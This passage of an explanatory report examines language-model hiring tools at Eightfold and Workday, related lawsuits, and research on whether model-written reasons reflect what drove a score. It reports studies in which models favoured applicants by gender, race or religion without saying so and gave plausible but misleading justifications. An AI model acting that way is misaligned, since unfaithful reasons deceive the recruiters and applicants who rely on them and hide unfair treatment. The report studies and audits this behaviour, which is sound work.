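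Reviewers can check many drivers without seeing every detail. The screen could first show the date, the type of entry and the organisation that supplied it, and reveal the rest only when the reviewer clicks. The software should record who opened each entry, so an organisation can notice staff looking up people whose cases they aren't handling. For the most sensitive files, a specially authorised colleague could confirm that the entry belongs to the right person and that the software counted it correctly, without telling the reviewer what it contains.

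Frozen copies need tighter limits than live records because they preserve mistakes and sensitive details that the organisation may have since corrected or deleted. Only staff handling appeals, corrections and audits should be able to open them, and the organisation should not use them to calculate new scores except to test a correction. Once the retention period ends, it should delete the personal details. It can keep counts of how often each input was wrong, because it will need them to find the sources that produce the most errors.

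## Hiring scores and reasons written by language models

COMPAS and NarxCare calculate their scores from fixed lists of inputs, so anyone with the formula can work out how much each input contributed. A CV, by contrast, is free text. If a recruiter asks a language model to rate a CV from 0 to 100 and explain the rating, the model returns a number and a written reason, with no list of inputs to divide the score among. The "main driver" of the score could mean the fact the written reason stresses, the fact that would change this applicant's score most if it were different, or the kind of fact that moves scores most across all applicants. Recent experiments show that these often differ.

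### What recruiters see

Some hiring software uses language models differently. Eightfold, a Californian company whose customers include Microsoft and PayPal, gives each applicant a Match Score from 0 to 5, which recruiters see as stars. According to Eightfold's *AI-powered talent matching*, language models convert the CV and the job description into lists of numbers that capture their meaning. The software adds features such as skill overlap and "hireability", an estimate of whether the applicant would join a company like the employer. A separate model, trained on tens of millions of past applications and their outcomes, combines these numbers and features into the score.

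An attribution method could list the score's drivers. Eightfold's *AI you can trust* says that recruiters get job-related explanations with every score, but it doesn't describe how the software produces them. An applicant might lose points for having worked at a certain kind of company, and a recruiter can only disagree with that if the screen shows that reason.

Workday, whose software is used by more than 11,500 organisations, relies more directly on a language model. In August 2026 it released an optional version of its Spotlight tool in which a language model checks the CV against each qualification for the job (Workday, 2026). The recruiter sees which qualifications the applicant meets, with an explanation for each and pointers to the relevant sections of the CV. A fixed rule then gives an A or B to applicants who meet every basic qualification and a C or D to the rest. Someone who meets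 nine of ten basic qualifications and every preferred one can't get better than a C, however favourable the explanations for the qualifications they meet. Someone who meets all ten and no preferred ones gets at least a B.

### What applicants can obtain, and the two lawsuits

Eightfold says applicants who log in can view and correct the CV information its system uses. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, two rejected applicants, sued the company in early 2026 because they want more than that. They argue in *Kistler et al v. Eightfold AI Inc. Complaint* that a Match Score is a consumer report under the FCRA, the law that covers credit bureaus. If so, an employer would have to give applicants a copy of the report and a chance to dispute it before rejecting them, whereas a lender only has to notify borrowers after refusing them. Applicants could also ask Eightfold for its sources. The complaint doesn't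 list a right to learn how much each fact contributed to the score.

The complaint alleges that Eightfold collects social media profiles, location data and internet activity. Eightfold denies scraping social media to assess applicants and says it uses data that applicants submit and that its customers authorise. Jacobs reports in *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce* that the CFPB issued guidance in 2024 supporting the plaintiffs' reading of the law, but later rescinded it. Eightfold moved the case to federal court and asked the judge to dismiss it. The court received the final brief on 9 July 2026 and cancelled the August hearing, choosing to decide from the written filings. The judge had not ruled when Mondaq's *Your Adverse-Action Workflow Starts Too Late* appeared.

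In the older case, Mobley v. Workday, Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's screening tools discriminated against applicants because of race, age and disability. In May 2025 the court provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 it allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law to proceed, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. In September the plaintiffs asked to represent a wider class. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the hearing is on 9 March 2027. The court has not decided whether the tools discriminated.

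Workday argues that, for the overwhelming majority of the people who joined, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It says that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This may weaken the claim that the software caused the rejections. It also shows how little a rejected applicant can find out, since a rejection looks the same with or without a score.

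### Why a reason need not report what moved the score

A language model writes a small piece of text at a time, choosing each piece based on everything before it. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for a score from 0 to 10, followed by a justification of at most two sentences. Because the model wrote the score first, the justification could not have affected it. The model only had to write sentences that fitted the CV and the score.

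Asking the model for a reason before the score lets the reason influence the score. But the model still has the whole CV when it produces the score, so a name or school can affect the score directly. The name can also affect which strengths and faults the reason mentions. Software such as Explingo puts SHAP contributions into words, so someone can at least check its sentences against the calculation.

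The researchers created freelancer profiles with every combination of certain characteristics, then fitted a weighted sum to Gemini's scores to estimate how much each characteristic affected them. They didn't rely on Gemini's justifications for this. The weights describe its scoring across many profiles, but don't show what drove any one score.

### Changing one detail

To find out what drove a score, an employer can change one detail of the CV, score it again, and check whether the written reason mentioned that detail. Suppose a model scores an applicant at about 71 and gives her lack of experience managing budgets as the reason, without mentioning her two-year employment gap. The employer scores each version of her CV five times because the scores vary a little.

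| Version of the CV | Five scores | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70, 72, 71, 69, 73 | 71 | |
| Same facts, reworded | 72, 71, 73, 70, 74 | 72 | +1 |
| Budget experience added | 72, 73, 71, 74, 70 | 72 | +1 |
| Employment gap filled | 78, 80, 77, 79, 76 | 78 | +7 |

Adding the supposedly missing experience raised her score no more than rewording the CV did, while filling the gap in her CV added seven points. If the shortlist starts at 75, the gap kept her off it, and a recruiter who read the written reason would have looked at the wrong part of her CV.

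The reworded version is needed because any edit can change a score. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) tests this effect by rewording CVs without changing the applicant's competence and counting how often two applicants swap places.

Researchers test the effect of a detail such as a name on many CVs, because one CV proves little. Suppose a model assesses 1,000 CVs twice, once with a woman's name and once with a man's. It makes the same decision both times for 920 of them, selects 60 for interview only with the woman's name, and selects 20 only with the man's. If the name made no difference, the 80 changed decisions should split about evenly, and a split of 60 to 20 is very unlikely to be chance. The woman's name raises the interview rate by (60 − 20) / 1,000, or four percentage points. The researchers then read the model's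 reasoning in those 80 cases to see whether it mentions the name.

### Decisions that moved without a mention

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran this test on seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models read 1,336 pairs of CVs and job descriptions, reasoned in writing and decided whether to interview each applicant. Another language model, which had not seen the decisions, proposed details that might affect them, and software changed these details one at a time. The researchers called an influence unmentioned if the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the changed decisions, or 24 of the 80 in the example above.

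Five of the seven models favored female applicants without mentioning it, and five did the same for applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black Americans. The effects were about three to five percentage points. One model, QwQ-32B, also favored applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description included no language requirement.

In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on a loan application when the researchers changed one sentence about the applicant's religion. It justified the rejection by treating the applicant's debts as too high for their income, and the approval by treating the same debts as acceptable given the applicant's creditworthiness. Each reason is plausible alone, so a loan officer who saw only one would have no cause to suspect that religion had affected the decision.

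The study has some weaknesses. The software's edits sometimes changed more than the intended detail, and a quality check removed 42% of the proposed details. All the CVs were for a software engineering job, so the preference for women might not appear for other jobs. The 30% limit also counts a model as having disclosed the influence of race when it mentions race only to call it irrelevant, even though race can still affect the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast, the model that mentioned demographic details most freely, often did this.

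### Evidence that reasons are still informative

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion by asking whether a model's stated reasons help someone predict what it will do next. They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on seven datasets. None covered hiring, but one was about whether an employee was likely to leave. A model answered a question and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted how it would answer a similar question, with and without seeing the explanation.

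The score for an explanation is the share of possible improvement it delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about how it decides.

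However, about 6% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong, including 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In the income-prediction task, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as likely when the new question changed a person's education, but no more likely when it changed their sex, race or age. Recruiters therefore can't assume that explanations are reliable about ordinary qualifications and misleading only about sensitive traits.

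The two studies are compatible. A reason can correctly convey that a model gives weight to recent experience, which predicts most of its decisions, and still omit the effect of a name that changes a few decisions in a hundred. A recruiter can treat the reason as fair evidence of the main factors in the model's decision, but not as evidence that nothing else affected it.

Models can also report, to some extent, how much weight they generally give each factor. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to make choices using known weights, then asked them what weights they used. The correlation between reported and actual weights was about 0.5 for both models, compared with 0.1 or less without the training. A correlation of 0.5 still leaves about three-quarters of the variation in the weights unexplained.

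Reasons for rejection are often that something is missing, which is easier to check. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested small open models on quiz questions about films and people. The models rejected possible answers on the grounds that the profile of the film or person lacked a fact, such as a date of death. In about 32% of the specific complaints in a pilot, the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. In one set of tests, the models switched to the rejected answer more often when Rastogi added a fact that really was missing than when the addition was an irrelevant sentence. The difference was not significant in two other sets. An employer would probably buy a much stronger model, but a recruiter can easily search a CV for a qualification reported as missing.

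Applicants may care more about what would have changed the result. An employer can ask the model, but should then test its answer by scoring the altered CV in a new conversation, where the first score can't influence the second. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models more often proposed changes that reversed their decisions. But instructions that made the proposals look more like human reasoning also made them less accurate, so an employer that adjusts its instructions until the reasons sound convincing could make them worse.

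### When the score itself is unsteady

A score can also depend on things that aren't in the CV. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), four language models compared pairs of CVs, and all four picked the stronger one significantly more often when it came second. A reason that discussed only the two applicants would leave out the effect of the order. Scoring each CV separately avoids this problem, but the same score meant different things depending on the model. A model could also change a CV's score without changing its recommendation on whether to shortlist the applicant. The factor that changes the score most may therefore have no effect on the decision, so an employer should test whichever output its recruiters act on.

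A change-one-detail test can also miss small effects. *Beyond the Name* (2026) used CVs without names or similar fields and found that models could still often infer an applicant's ethnic background from the prose, but any effect common to the models was smaller than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. Most of the models also shortlisted every applicant, so there were no differences in shortlisting to measure. This doesn't contradict Arcuschin and colleagues, who changed names and other explicit details. *Beyond the Name* warns that such tests can't separate very small effects from noise, so finding no effect doesn't prove that a model ignores ethnicity.

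### Alternatives to a free-form reason

An employer can ask the model to judge a fixed list of criteria and quote the passage that supports each judgement. Workday's new screen does something close to this by pointing to sections of the CV. The recruiter can check each judgement in seconds, and software can confirm that the quoted words appear in the CV. The model also can't give a vague complaint about "fit" as a reason unless someone adds fit to the list.

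But even a genuine quotation may not be what produced the judgement. A model might treat "led a team of four" as proof of leadership when the CV has one name and as too little experience when it has another, and quote the same words each time. It also can't quote something that is absent, so the recruiter has to search the whole CV before accepting that a qualification is missing. The result also depends on the list of basic qualifications. If it includes an unnecessary degree, the software will reliably mark down people who don't have one.

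Another approach is to remove each passage in turn and see how far the score falls. This measures the passage's effect directly, without relying on anything the model writes about itself. It takes more computing, since a CV with 12 passages needs 65 runs if the employer scores the original and each shortened version five times. Repeated information in the CV is a bigger problem. If an applicant mentions a nursing licence twice, removing either mention may change nothing, and the licence will look unimportant. Removing a job also creates an employment gap, so the fall in the score combines the effect of the lost experience with the penalty for the gap. The method also can't find the effect of something the CV never contained.

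In a third design, the model only extracts facts, such as years of relevant experience, and a simple formula scores them. Each fact's contribution to the score is then exact, and a recruiter can correct a fact and recalculate. Suppose the formula gives four points for each year of experience, and the model records four years instead of seven because it overlooks an early job. The screen shows "4 years: 16 points". The recruiter opens the passages behind it, finds the missing job and corrects the number of years, which raises the score by 12. An applicant's name can't affect the formula directly, though it could still affect what the model extracts. The formula will miss any strength that its designers didn't anticipate. It can also penalise employment gaps as harshly as a language model does, although the penalty is visible in the formula.

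Extraction with a formula works best when the important facts are easy to count. Criteria with quotations suit requirements that need judgement, such as whether someone has managed a difficult project. Removing passages works better as an occasional audit than as information shown to recruiters for every applicant. With any of these methods, the employer still has to test whether changing names and other details in a sample of CVs changes the scores, because none can rule out an influence that the screen doesn't show.

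### What California requires of employers

California has two sets of rules on automated decisions in hiring. Since 1 October 2025, rules from the state's Civil Rights Council have explicitly applied employment discrimination law to automated systems. They cover even software that only helps a person decide, so they still apply when a recruiter makes the final choice. Employers must keep the related data for four years, and evidence that they tested for bias, or failed to, can count in a discrimination case.

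The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to meet the requirements for it. From then on, employers covered by the state's privacy law must tell applicants before using the technology, explain how it works and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. For example, an employer need not offer an opt-out for a hiring tool it uses only to assess ability to do the job, if the tool works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate. Applicants can also ask how the technology processed their information and how the employer used the result, although the employer may withhold trade secrets.

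These privacy rules apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To fall outside them, an employer needs a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who reads only the score and a model-written reason would have trouble meeting the requirement to analyse other information. An employer that is covered shouldn't simply forward the model's reason to an applicant who asks. In the invented example, the applicant would conclude that she needed budget experience, when the model had marked her down for the gap.
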